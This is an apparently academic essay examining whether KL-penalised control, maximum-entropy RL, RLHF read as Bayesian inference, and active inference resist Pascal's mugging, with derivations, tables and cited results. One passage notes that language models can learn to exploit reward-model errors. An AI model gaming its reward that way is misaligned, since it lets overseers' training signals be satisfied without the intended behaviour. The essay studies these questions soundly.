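Ito and Kashima trained risk-averse and risk-seeking agents to swing up and balance a simulated pendulum of length 1.0, and found no significant differences in performance. They then tested one trained policy for each value of $\eta$, without retraining, on pendulums of length 1.25 and 1.5. Policies with a larger $\eta$ performed better. At $\eta=0.02$ the distribution of costs hardly changed, while the ordinary agent with $\eta=0$ developed a second cluster of very high-cost runs on the longest pendulum. Performance worsened most for the risk-seeking policies. This is fairly weak evidence, since it comes from one task and one policy per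 setting, but it agrees with older results on risk-averse control.

Learning failed entirely once $|\eta|$ exceeded 0.03, because the updates contain exponentials of $\eta$ times the estimated cost and became numerically unstable. Ito and Kashima say that the usable range depends on the scale of the costs. Even at $\eta=0.02$, the setting that did best on the altered pendulums, an agent whose default is equally likely to pay or refuse the standard offer would be more likely to pay once the threatened loss passed about 1,190 units. The maximizer would pay only once the loss passed $10^{12}$ units.

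## KL-penalised control: how much a default policy slows a large payoff

KL-penalised control removes the optimism of exact conditioning by letting inference change only the agent's policy. The agent maximises expected utility minus a penalty for KL divergence from its default policy. The mugger then has to promise about $10^{12}$ units, whereas 28 were enough under exact conditioning.

### Freezing the world

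Levine derives this agent as an approximation to exact conditioning. He looks for the distribution over paths that is closest, in KL divergence, to the distribution conditioned on success, considering only those that leave the probabilities of the world's responses unchanged. Statisticians call this variational inference, which means replacing a distribution that is hard to work with by the nearest member of a simpler family.

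The world's probabilities appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel. The policy then has to maximise the expected total, over all steps, of

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

and the backward step becomes

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

This is a plain average, where exact conditioning had the logarithm of an average exponential.

For a single decision at temperature $\tau$, the agent maximises

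$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a)-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

$$J(\pi)=\tau\ln Z-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{u(a)/\tau}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. The policy does not affect $\tau\ln Z$, and the remaining term is zero if $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, the softmax rule with a default.

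Several fields use this formula. With a uniform default, the penalty is equivalent to a bonus for entropy (how evenly the policy spreads its probability). Researchers call this case maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and use the name KL control for other defaults. In *Path Integral Control and Bounded Rationality*, Braun, Ortega and colleagues apply the formula to whole trajectories of a continuously moving system and recover a method that roboticists had developed separately.

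### The standard offer

The agent now multiplies the payoff by its credence before taking the exponential. Its log-odds of paying are

$$\ln\frac{\pi(\text{pay})}{\pi(\text{refuse})}=\ln\frac{\pi_0(\text{pay})}{\pi_0(\text{refuse})}+\frac{pL-1}{\tau}.$$

Nothing on the right-hand side limits the effect of $L$. The table shows the probability of paying at a temperature of 1.

| Payoff $L$ | Maximizer | Even default | Default $10^{-6}$ |
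|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{11}$ | refuses | 29% | 0.00004% |
| $10^{12}$ | indifferent | 50% | 0.0001% |
| $10^{13}$ | pays | 99.99% | 0.8% |
| $1.5\times10^{13}$ | pays | over 99.99% | 55% |
| $2\times10^{13}$ | pays | over 99.99% | 99.4% |

With a default policy that pays one time in a million, the promise at which the agent is equally likely to pay or refuse rises from $10^{12}$ to about $1.5\times10^{13}$. Doubling the promise from $10^{13}$ to $2\times10^{13}$ takes the agent from almost always refusing to almost always paying.

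The advantage of paying is $pL-1$ whether the offer is a promise or a threat, so both have the same effect. The agent fails both tests at about the same stakes as the maximizer.

Like the maximizer, the agent requires a promised payoff ten times larger when its credence in the promise is ten times smaller. Making the default probability ten times smaller has far less effect, adding $2.3\times10^{12}$ to the required payoff. A default probability of $10^{-100}$ therefore raises the even point only to $2.3\times10^{14}$.

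The default also barely helps against larger demands. If the mugger wants $10^{12}$ units of damage, the one-in-a-million default adds about $1.4\times10^{13}$ to the maximizer's threshold of $10^{24}$, an increase of one part in 70 billion. The agent almost always refuses below the threshold and agrees above it, so it does hardly better than a maximizer on the loss test.

### Why the price is logarithmic

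If the agent's default probability of paying the mugger is $10^{-6}$, paying with certainty incurs a KL penalty of $\tau\ln(10^6)$, or 13.8 units at a temperature of 1. This is the largest penalty the mugger's offer has to outweigh, because the probability of paying can't exceed 1.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive this logarithm from three assumptions about the cost of deliberation. The cost of making an event certain depends only on its probability, less probable events cost more, and the costs of successive steps add up. Only a multiple of $-\ln(\text{probability})$ satisfies all three. Raising a probability from one in a million to certainty therefore takes six tenfold steps, each adding 2.3 nats to the cost. In their physical model, a piston pushes a gas molecule into a fraction of its box, which takes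 work proportional to the logarithm of that fraction.

Because KL penalties add across actions, they give some extra protection when a plan needs several unusual actions. If the mugger's scheme has ten steps, each with a default probability of $10^{-6}$, the total penalty is 138 nats. The break-even payoff is still only $1.4\times10^{14}$.

Ortega and Braun use the theory to describe agents with limited resources. Their example is an antelope choosing which way to run from a predator, which would be eaten before it had compared every route. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, turn the idea into a search procedure:

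1. Draw an action from the default policy.
2. Accept it with probability $\exp((u(a)-u^*)/\tau)$, where $u^*$ is the highest expected utility on offer.
3. If it fails, draw again.

The accepted action follows the softmax policy exactly. In the standard offer with $L=10^{14}$ and a default of $10^{-6}$, paying is worth 99 and refusing is worth 0. Nearly every draw is a refusal, which the agent accepts with probability $e^{-99}$, or about $10^{-43}$. It takes a million draws on average to get "pay", which the agent accepts immediately. A larger promise does not lengthen the search, because the agent already rejects almost every refusal.

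In information-theoretic bounded rationality, the default policy is where deliberation starts, and an agent with more resources moves further from it. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) describes an agent that tries to maximise ordinary expected utility but runs out of resources. To an outside observer, it seems to be weighing utility against an information penalty. On that reading, the KL-penalised agent is a maximizer that stops early, and even a short search will pick out a large enough payoff.

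Only a default probability of exactly zero rules out an action completely, because the search then never samples it. But an agent whose default probability of paying is zero never pays anyone, so it fails the evidence test.

### Units and temperature

The penalty for departing from the default policy is measured in nats, and the temperature converts it into utility. Ortega and colleagues call the temperature an exchange rate between nats and utility. The agent's resistance to a large payoff therefore depends on the units its designer chooses for utility.

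Suppose utility is measured in happy days, as in Bostrom's dialogue, and the temperature is 1. If the default policy pays with probability $10^{-6}$, the even point is $1.5\times10^{13}$ days. If the designer converts the utilities to hours without changing the temperature, paying lowers utility by 24 units but overcoming the default still takes 13.8, so the even point falls to $1.6\times10^{12}$ days. In years, it rises to $5\times10^{15}$ days. An expected-utility maximizer makes the same choices in all three units.

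Levine points out that a designer can get the same effect as dividing the reward by a temperature by rescaling the reward. He also notes that infinitely large rewards turn the agent back into an ordinary reward maximizer. In the standard offer, the mugger's promise makes the rewards large.

Raising the temperature to $\tau=10^6$, with a default of $10^{-6}$, raises the even point to $1.4\times10^{19}$. But the agent then pays only 1.6 times in a million in the evidence test, whereas at $\tau=1$ it pays practically every time.

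No temperature avoids this trade-off, because the policy depends on credence and payoff only through their product. A payoff of a million at a credence of 1/2 has the same expected value as a payoff of $5\times10^{17}$ at a credence of $10^{-12}$, so the agent is equally likely to pay for either. An agent that passes the evidence test will therefore also pay a mugger who names the larger figure. A designer could choose a default that treats strangers with fantastic stories differently from well-supported offers, but that difference would again affect the agent's choice only through its logarithm.

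### Language models and the Bayesian reading

Developers have used the same formula to train language models. They start with a model that has learned to predict text and adjust it so its responses score well on a reward model, which estimates what people prefer. A KL penalty keeps the adjusted model close to the original.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this training as Bayesian updating. The original model is the prior and the reward $r$ provides the evidence. Training approximates the posterior, which is the softmax policy $\pi^*$ with whole pieces of text as the actions and $\beta$ as the temperature.

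Korbak and colleagues argue that plain reward maximisation is the wrong aim for a language model, even with a perfect reward. If one text has the highest reward, the best policy is to produce that text every time. Researchers have seen milder versions of this collapse in translation, summarisation and dialogue, where models lost fluency and variety. The KL penalty prevents this collapse. Korbak and colleagues add that a related method, Generative Distributional Control, gets comparable results by minimising a different divergence, which can't be expressed as reward maximisation. They therefore attribute the results to minimising a divergence rather than to maximising reward.

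Later work adopted this reading. *SuperHF* (2023) uses it to explain why a KL penalty belongs in the training objective, and *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) restates the derivation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the reward as specifying a log-likelihood, and a strong penalty as keeping the update modest.

Interpreting KL-penalised control as Bayesian inference does not make the model cautious about extraordinary rewards, because the "evidence" is $\exp(r/\beta)$, which has no upper limit and does not depend on whether the reward model's score is trustworthy. Suppose the original model would write a certain response once in a billion attempts, and all its other responses have equal rewards. With $\beta=0.1$, an extra reward of about 2.1 makes the rare response as likely as all the others combined.

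Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that reward models have such errors and that language models can learn to exploit them. They also say the Bayesian view helps little in choosing settings such as $\beta$ and does not yet explain why reward grows roughly as the square root of KL divergence during training.

The view separates what the designer wants from how the training achieves it, so the designer can choose a likelihood other than the exponential. For a system that must never swear, Korbak and colleagues suggest giving every text with a curse zero weight and leaving the others in their original proportions. This has the same effect as a zero prior on those texts, so no reward can overcome it, but the designer has to know in advance what to forbid.

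In practice, the explicit penalty may matter less than the theory implies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which adding the penalty increased the reward from the imperfect reward model at a given KL divergence, but not the true reward. Stopping training early did about as well.

### Robustness to altered rewards

Some theorems show that agents with a KL or entropy penalty are robust to changes in their rewards, even when an adversary picks the changes. These results might appear to cover mugging, because a mugger is an adversary who tries to change the agent's estimate of a payoff.

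Ortega and Lee prove that an agent maximising expected utility minus a KL penalty is in effect playing a game. It chooses a policy, and an imaginary adversary then subtracts an amount $\Delta(a)$ from the utility of each action. The adversary pays a penalty that grows exponentially with the size of the cuts. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turn that penalty into a limit on what the adversary may do:

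$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}\le 1.$$

The rewards that an adversary can produce within this limit form the robust set. A short argument shows what the agent gains. For any policy $\pi$, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}}{\pi(a)}\;\le\;\ln\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}\;\le\;0.$$

The left side equals the average cut divided by $\tau$, minus the KL divergence. Rearranging gives

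$$\sum_a\pi(a)\Delta(a)\le\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

An adversary that stays within the limit can therefore reduce the policy's expected reward by at most the KL penalty already subtracted in $J(\pi)$, so the policy still earns at least $J(\pi)$ on average. The worst case is $\Delta(a)=\tau\ln(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$, which lowers the reward for actions that the policy makes more likely than the default does and raises it for those it makes less likely.

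In Branwen's coin flip, the softmax agent with an even default scores 0.62. The worst adversary cuts the value of accepting from 1 to 0.62 and raises the value of declining from 0 to 0.62, which leaves the agent indifferent between the two. Ortega and Lee prove that this indifference holds in general.

The limit also means the guarantee covers cuts to an action's value of at most $\tau\ln(1/\pi_0(a))$, the same logarithmic term as before. If the default probability of paying is $10^{-6}$, that is 13.8 units. Suppose a mugger falsely promises $10^{14}$, and the agent values paying at 99 when it is really worth −1. The cut is 100, far outside the robust set, and the agent pays almost every time. If the lie had been small enough for the guarantee to cover, the agent would have paid no more than half the time.

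For threats the guarantee is weaker still. An agent with this default refuses 99.9999% of the time before it considers any payoff, so the adversary can cut the value of refusing by only about a millionth of a unit. With $p=10^{-12}$, a threat of just over a million units exceeds that limit.

The theorems also apply to a policy that stays fixed while the rewards change. The mugger speaks before the agent chooses, and the agent uses the mugger's claim to work out a new policy. A guarantee about the old policy's performance doesn't limit how much the new policy will differ from it.

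Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, give a physical example of how this robustness helps. They trained simulated robots to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned a single route, and the puck almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes, some of which still worked.

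For changes in how the world behaves, their proof requires the agent to train on roughly the logarithm of its true reward. That would slow a mugger enormously. If refusing leaves the agent with a true reward of 2 and paying leaves it with 1 plus any payoff, an agent with an even default holds out until the promised payoff has about 300 billion digits. But a maximizer could take the same logarithm, and a mugger can write a larger number with a few of Yudkowsky's arrows, such as 3↑↑4, which has over 3 trillion digits.

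The theorists disagree about whether a stronger penalty makes an agent more robust to changed rewards. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, Eysenbach and Levine argue in an appendix that it may make the agent less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues attribute this conclusion to the use of entropy instead of KL divergence. Without $\pi_0$ in the limit above, every $\Delta(a)$ has to be zero or negative, so the imaginary adversary can only raise rewards. With the default policy restored, the adversary can cut rewards, and a stronger penalty allows larger cuts. In Brekelmans and colleagues' grid-world experiment, an agent earned 5 for reaching a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water. The strongly penalised agent withstood larger cuts but started from a lower score.

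*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extends the result to a wide family of penalties and proves that the penalised policy is also optimal for an ordinary maximizer facing the adversary's worst-case reward. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves a kind of converse. For any set of possible rewards, some reward function makes a maximum-entropy agent behave as well as possible in the worst case. The proof sets that reward to the logarithm of the desired policy, so the designer must already know that policy. One could build a mugger-proof agent this way, but its resistance would come from the reward the designer wrote.

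### An agent that neglects a good bet

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) describes a decision problem in which the softmax policy seems almost too cautious. An agent chooses repeatedly among $N$ actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 either always gives 2 or always gives −2, and the agent considers the two cases equally likely. Every other action gives 0.999.

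Trying action 2 once reveals whether it yields 2 or −2. If it yields 2, the agent gains an extra unit in every later round, and if it yields −2, the agent has lost 3 units compared with action 1 and can switch back. Over 1,000 rounds, trying action 2 immediately gains about 500 units on average.

The softmax agent uses only the expected reward, which is 0 for action 2. With 100 actions and a temperature of 0.1, it picks action 2 about once in 2.2 million rounds. The table shows how much less reward each method earns, on average, than an agent that knew the answer from the start.

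| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 |
| K-learning | at most 2.2 |
| Softmax (soft Q-learning) | grows at least in proportion to $N$ |

Thompson sampling draws one possible world from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true. The softmax agent's loss grows in proportion to $N$ only at a very high temperature, where the agent picks actions at random. At ordinary temperatures, the loss typically grows exponentially.

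The same weakness appeared in a larger test called DeepSea. The agent starts at the top left of an $N\times N$ grid, drops one row at each step, and moves left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only substantial reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent has to move right every time to reach it. Random moves succeed once in $2^N$ attempts on average. Thompson sampling and K-learning learned to solve large grids, while soft Q-learning did not. The results were similar with small neural networks and lookup tables. O'Donoghue and colleagues stress that softmax methods can do very well where exploration is not the main difficulty.

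This agent passes up action 2 because it ignores the value of finding out what the action pays, but it still responds to the expected payoff in full. If the good case paid 100 instead of 2, the expected reward would be 49 and the agent would choose action 2 practically every time. In a 20-row DeepSea grid, random moves reach the corner about once in a million attempts, but an agent that knew of the reward would need only 13.9 nats to overcome that default. A mugger tells the agent about the reward, so the agent doesn't have to discover it. The agent can therefore pass up an even chance of a modest lasting gain and still give a mugger its money for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a huge payoff.

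K-learning corrects the neglect by averaging the exponential of an action's value over the agent's uncertainty about that value. With 100 actions and a temperature of 0.1, the agent then chooses action 2 about 99% of the time. But the agent is also uncertain whether the mugger is honest. Averaging exponentials over that uncertainty at a temperature of 1 gives the same odds as exact conditioning. If the default policy is split evenly between giving in and refusing, the payoff at which the agent is equally likely to do either therefore falls back to 28 units.

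The practical version of K-learning replaces the full average with the expected reward plus a bonus of $\sigma^2/(2n\tau)$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action and $\sigma$ is a constant fixed in advance. A larger promised payoff therefore cannot raise the bonus, but the expected reward still rises by $pL$.

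## Active inference: goals as a distribution over preferred outcomes

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that grew out of neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain. An active inference agent has one probability distribution for what it expects to happen and another for what it wants to happen, and it acts to bring the two together. Because its goal is a set of probabilities that add up to 1, a mugger might seem to have no payoff to inflate.

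In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems and AI alignment, describes someone who predicts that they will be holding a cup of tea but isn't holding one. They can remove the error by changing the prediction or by picking up the cup. Kulveit says neuroscientists now broadly accept that brains predict their sensory inputs, but that extending this idea to action is more controversial.

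### Choosing a plan

The agent needs a generative model, a probability distribution over the hidden states of the world and the observations they produce, given the agent's actions. *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated mouse in a T-shaped maze. Cheese is in either the upper left or upper right arm, with equal probability, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. The mouse has two moves and cannot leave an upper arm once it has entered. Its model covers where each move leads and what it will see there.

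An active inference agent's goal is a preference distribution $C$, which gives higher probability to outcomes the agent prefers. In a maze example, Sajid and colleagues assign a log-preference of 6 to finding the cheese, −6 to the wrong arm and 0 to everything else. Finding the cheese is therefore about 400 times as probable under $C$ as standing in the middle of the maze.

For each plan $\pi$, the agent predicts what will happen and calculates the plan's expected free energy:

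$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(s\mid\pi)\,\|\,C(s)\big]}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

Here $Q(s\mid\pi)$ is the predicted distribution over states, $P(o\mid s)$ is the probability of an observation in a given state, and $H$ is entropy. Risk is the divergence of this predicted distribution from the preferred one. Ambiguity is how unsure the agent would be about its observations even if it knew the state. The agent gives each plan a probability proportional to $\exp(-G(\pi))$, which is the softmax rule again.

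To turn a reward into a preference distribution, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, set

$$C(o)\propto\exp(u(o)/\tau),$$

where $u$ is the reward or utility of an outcome and $\tau$ is the temperature. (They write the formula with $\beta=1/\tau$.) Control as inference used the same exponential, but as the probability of an invented optimality variable. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) credits Millidge and colleagues with showing that this is the main difference between the two frameworks.

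### More than one expected free energy

The literature does not agree on a single definition of expected free energy. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, compare four formulas:

- risk over states plus ambiguity, as above;
- risk over observations plus ambiguity;
- minus the information gain, minus the expected log-preference;
- expected energy minus entropy.

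They try to derive all four formulas from one starting point. They can derive them all from risk over observations, but they know of no rigorous justification for starting there. Starting from risk over states has a justification, but it yields only the risk-over-states formula and the energy formula.

Recovering all four also requires the preferred observations to be the ones that the preferred states would produce. When the agent's senses are imperfect, this constraint rules out many preferences. For example, if a sensor has two readings and is right 90% of the time, no preference over states can give either reading a probability above 0.9. The agent therefore cannot prefer one reading to the other by more than $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 nats.

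### The claim that mugging-free goals are distributions

A reader of Scott Alexander's blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (Alexander, 2018) asked whether there are priors that cannot be represented as utility functions, or utility functions that cannot be represented as priors. Eli Sennesh, then a PhD student in the area, answered that the two are "isomorphic, via the Complete Class Theorem". According to Sennesh, any utility function "for which Pascal's Mugging doesn't happen" can be written as a distribution and used in active inference.

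Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, had understood that mugging arises whenever utility grows at least as fast as probability shrinks, and asked for more detail. Sennesh replied that the theorem covers bounded utility functions, and that the Boltzmann distribution, $C\propto\exp(u)$, converts them into distributions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the same formula using paperclips as an example. Each extra paperclip might make a world 10% more likely for an agent that mildly wants paperclips, and twice as likely for one that wants them badly.

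The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2025) reads the formula in the opposite direction, taking the logarithm of each outcome's preference probability as its utility. Ignoring the value of information, an active inference agent then maximises expected utility, so Ngo treats expected utility maximisation as a special case of active inference.

If Sennesh's claim is right, active inference agents could have only safe goals. Ngo's reading suggests that an active inference agent should be about as vulnerable to Pascal's mugging as any other maximizer.

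### What the complete class theorem proves

The complete class theorem, from statistics, is about choosing a decision rule without knowing some fact about the world. A loss function fixes how bad each choice would be in each possible case. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in some. A rule is Bayes if it minimises average loss under some prior distribution over the unknown fact. *On Experiments* (2025) gives the theorem in a simple form, in which a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes for some prior.

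The full theorem holds only under certain conditions. Abraham Wald proved a version for compact parameter spaces (*On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, 2016), where a set of numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) also requires each rule's expected loss to vary continuously with the unknown fact, and the set of achievable losses to include its lower edge. Under those conditions, for any rule there is a Bayes rule that does at least as well whatever the unknown fact is.

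In the promise form of the standard offer, the agent doesn't know whether the mugger is honest. Paying is better if the mugger is honest and refusing is better otherwise, so both choices are admissible. Refusing is Bayes for any credence in the mugger's honesty below $1/L$, and paying is Bayes for any credence above it. An agent that hands over its wallet for a one-in-a-trillion chance of $10^{14}$ units satisfies the theorem.

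The prior in the theorem is a distribution over facts, and the user supplies the loss function. The theorem does not turn that loss function into a distribution over preferred outcomes, so Sennesh's claim depends entirely on the Boltzmann formula.

### Why large stakes win

To see what the Boltzmann formula does, take outcomes that the agent can observe, and suppose there are $N$ of them. Risk over observations is the expected value of $-\ln C(o)$ minus the entropy of the predicted observations. Adding ambiguity gives back the part of that entropy that would remain even if the agent knew the state. What is left is the information gain $I(\pi)$, the amount that the observations are expected to teach the agent about the hidden state:

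$$G(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}[\ln C(o)]-I(\pi).$$

An observation cannot carry more information than its own entropy, and the entropy of $N$ outcomes is at most $\ln N$. If $C\propto\exp(u/\tau)$, the advantage of plan $a$ over plan $b$ is therefore

$$G(b)-G(a)=\frac{u(a)-u(b)}{\tau}+\big[I(a)-I(b)\big],\qquad \big|I(a)-I(b)\big|\le\ln N,$$

where $u(a)$ and $u(b)$ are expected utilities. The utility term can grow without limit but the information term cannot, so at large stakes the agent ranks its plans as a maximizer of log-preference would.

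Another commenter under Alexander's post, vV_Vv, gives an example in which information matters more. Action A leads to state 0 with probability 99% and action B with probability 50%, and state 0 is better than state 1 by 0.001 units. The expected-utility maximizer picks A. At a temperature of 1, an active inference agent that observes the state directly picks B, because B's outcome has 0.64 nats more entropy. It switches to A once state 0 is better by 1.3 units.

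Even with a million possible outcomes, $\ln N$ is only 13.8. If the agent would learn 13.8 nats more from refusing the mugger than from paying, the required payoff would rise from $10^{12}$ to about $1.5\times10^{13}$. A default policy that pays one time in a million had the same effect under KL-penalised control. A plan with many observations can provide more information, but only in proportion to the number of observations.

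### The threat and the promise

In the threat form, at a temperature of 1, the threatened loss has a probability under the preference distribution that is $e^{-L}$ times the probability of keeping the money. If $L=10^{12}$, that factor has over 434 billion zeros after the decimal point.

This small probability measures how strongly the agent prefers the outcome, not how likely the agent thinks it is. Taking the logarithm recovers the full loss of $L$, so the agent can't ignore the outcome and, like the maximizer, prefers to pay once $L$ passes about $10^{12}$. The agent also expects to learn whether the threat was real if it refuses. That information is worth $2.9\times10^{-11}$ nats and raises the threshold by about 29 units in a trillion.

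The promise form seems harder for the mugger, since no outcome can have a preference probability above 1. The three possible outcomes have weights of 1 for keeping the money, $e^{-1}$ for paying and getting nothing, and $e^{L-1}$ for paying and collecting. Dividing by their sum makes them add up to 1. For large $L$, the results are approximately:

| Outcome | Utility | Log-preference after normalising |
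|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | $0$ | $-(L-1)$ |
| Pay, get nothing | $-1$ | $-L$ |
| Pay, collect | $L-1$ | $0$ |

The preference distribution puts nearly all its probability on the jackpot, so the agent now strongly disprefers keeping the money. Refusing has an expected log-preference of $-(L-1)$, and paying has $-(1-p)L$. Paying exceeds refusing by $pL-1$, exactly as for the maximizer, because normalising shifts every log-preference equally.

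With a finite list of outcomes, the agent fails the promise and threat tests at about the same stakes as an expected-utility maximizer. It passes the evidence test because it still gives full weight to its credences.

### Infinitely many outcomes

A finite list of outcomes can be rewritten after each new promise, but an infinite list already contains everything the mugger could name, so the probabilities across all of it must add up to 1. This limits how good a promised outcome can be for the agent, but not how bad a threatened one can be.

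Suppose refusing leads to an outcome with preference probability $c$. No other outcome can have a probability above 1, so none can be more than $\ln(1/c)$ nats better. If $c=10^{-100}$, this limit is about 230 nats. A promise of the best possible outcome, believed with probability $10^{-12}$, then adds less than a billionth of a nat to the value of paying, so the agent passes the promise test. The designer can choose $c$ small enough for the agent to pass the evidence test too. If $c=e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, the limit is a million nats, which is high enough to represent a payoff of a million units. The agent then pays when it has good evidence for that payoff, and still ignores any promise it believes with probability $10^{-12}$.

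Threats have no such limit, because infinitely many positive probabilities can add up to 1 only if they get arbitrarily close to zero, which means their logarithms have no lower bound. The designer can choose only how quickly the preferences fall. The table shows three choices for an agent that cares about the number of victims $n$, where paying lowers the log-preference by 1.

| Preference for $n$ victims, in proportion to | Log-preference lost | Number of victims at which the agent pays |
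|---|---|---|
| $e^{-n^2/2}$ | $n^2/2$ | 1.4 million |
| $e^{-n}$ | $n$ | $10^{12}$ |
| $1/(n+1)^2$ | $2\ln(n+1)$ | a number with 217 billion digits |

The last agent is very hard to threaten, but 3↑↑4 victims would be enough.

These results contradict Sennesh's claim in both directions. Expressing a goal as a distribution doesn't make it safe, since every agent in the table has such a goal and gives in to a large enough threat. Some safe goals also can't be expressed as distributions. If utility is bounded, $\exp(u)$ stays above some fixed positive number for every outcome, so its sum over infinitely many outcomes is infinite. The Boltzmann formula therefore cannot normalise bounded utility functions over an infinite list of outcomes, even though Sennesh cites these functions as the ones the theorem covers.

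One repair is to multiply $\exp(u)$ by a baseline distribution that does add up to 1. The baseline then becomes part of the preference, so a mugger could threaten the agent with something harmless but extremely rare under the baseline, and the agent would pay to avoid it.

### Continuous outcomes

Many models use continuous quantities, such as temperature or position. Da Costa and colleagues, for example, illustrate their argument with a bell-shaped preference over points on a line. The log-preference is highest at the centre and falls with the square of the distance from it, which limits how much a promised outcome can add but lets the loss from a threatened one grow quickly. Suppose an agent prefers a body temperature of 37 °C, with a standard deviation of half a degree. If it had a credence of $10^{-12}$ in a threat to change its temperature by about 700,000 degrees, it would give up 1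 nat of log-preference to avoid it.

Other preference densities put no cap on the value of a promise. A probability density can exceed 1 as long as the area under it is 1, so a designer could give it ever taller and thinner spikes. If the $n$th spike has height $e^n$ and width $e^{-2n}$, the total area is finite but the log-density has no upper limit. A promise to put the agent exactly on the $n$th spike is then worth $n$ nats to an agent that maximises expected log-density. The promise is unattractive to an agent that minimises risk alone, because such a precise prediction has very low entropy, which adds $2n$ nats to the plan's risk. Including ambiguity in the objective can make the promise attractive again, because precise observations have low ambiguity.

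Log-density also depends on how the designer measures the outcome. With a flat density over incomes from $0 to $1 million, the agent has no preference between incomes in that range. If the designer rewrites the same distribution in terms of the logarithm of income, the density rises in proportion to income, and the agent prefers $1 million to $1,000 by 6.9 nats.

### Preferences fixed before the claim

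The promise worked on a finite list because the agent rebuilt its preferences to include the jackpot, which it need not do. Kulveit writes that active inference represents basic drives as "fixed priors", which do not update. A person whose body temperature drops still expects to be warm, so the prediction error persists until they act, such as by putting on a sweater.

An agent whose preferences over a finite list of outcomes are fixed in this way has a best and a worst outcome. The mouse's log-preferences run from −6 to 6, so a claim it believes with probability $10^{-12}$ can change the difference between two plans' scores by at most about $1.2\times10^{-11}$ nats. The mouse easily passes the promise and threat tests. It would pass the evidence test only if its list included a payoff of a million units.

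The agent still needs a way to classify an outcome that is not on its list. If it gives the new outcome a preference probability of zero, the log-preference is minus infinity, and any plan with any chance of leading to that outcome has infinite expected free energy. The agent would refuse every promise of an unfamiliar reward and give in to every threat of an unfamiliar harm, however unlikely. If all its plans had some chance of an unfamiliar result, it could not rank them at all. A catch-all category such as "something else very bad" avoids this, but its fixed preference is then a lower bound on utility, which an expected-utility maximizer could also adopt.

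### Payoffs the agent never sees

Yudkowsky's mugger threatens people outside our universe, whose fate the agent would never observe, so it matters a lot whether the agent's preferences are about states or observations.

Risk over states gives the usual threshold of $10^{12}$, because the agent's beliefs about hidden states still include the victims. The agent could instead use risk over observations and derive its preferred observations from its preferred states, as Champion and colleagues' constraint requires. If the mugger then promises a hidden payoff and the agent pays, it will see only that it has paid. But it most wants a world in which it paid and the payoff arrived, so "I have paid" becomes a highly preferred observation. At a temperature of 1, the agent prefers to pay once the promise exceeds about half a unit, whether its credence is one in a trillion or one in a googol. Hidden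 threats have no effect, because an agent that refuses will see only that it kept its money, whether or not anyone suffers.

Champion and colleagues quote a paper by Parr and Friston that compares this aspect of active inference to a "crooked scientist" who designs experiments to confirm what they already believe. The comparison fits here because the agent pays to see the evidence that a good world would produce.

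A designer can avoid the problem by writing preferences directly over observations, but the agent then ignores all claims about things it will never see, including true ones.

### Reversing the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, and active inference measures the divergence of the predictions from the preferences. An agent could instead minimise the reverse, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[C\,\|\,Q]$, which is large when the agent's plan makes some preferred outcome very unlikely. Such an agent tries to produce outcomes in the proportions that $C$ gives them. vV_Vv used this reverse divergence to argue that matching a distribution differs from maximising utility, and found that the agent would choose action B. Christiano replied that the comparison also needs a temperature, and agreed that an agent using the simple formula would favour actions with unpredictable results.

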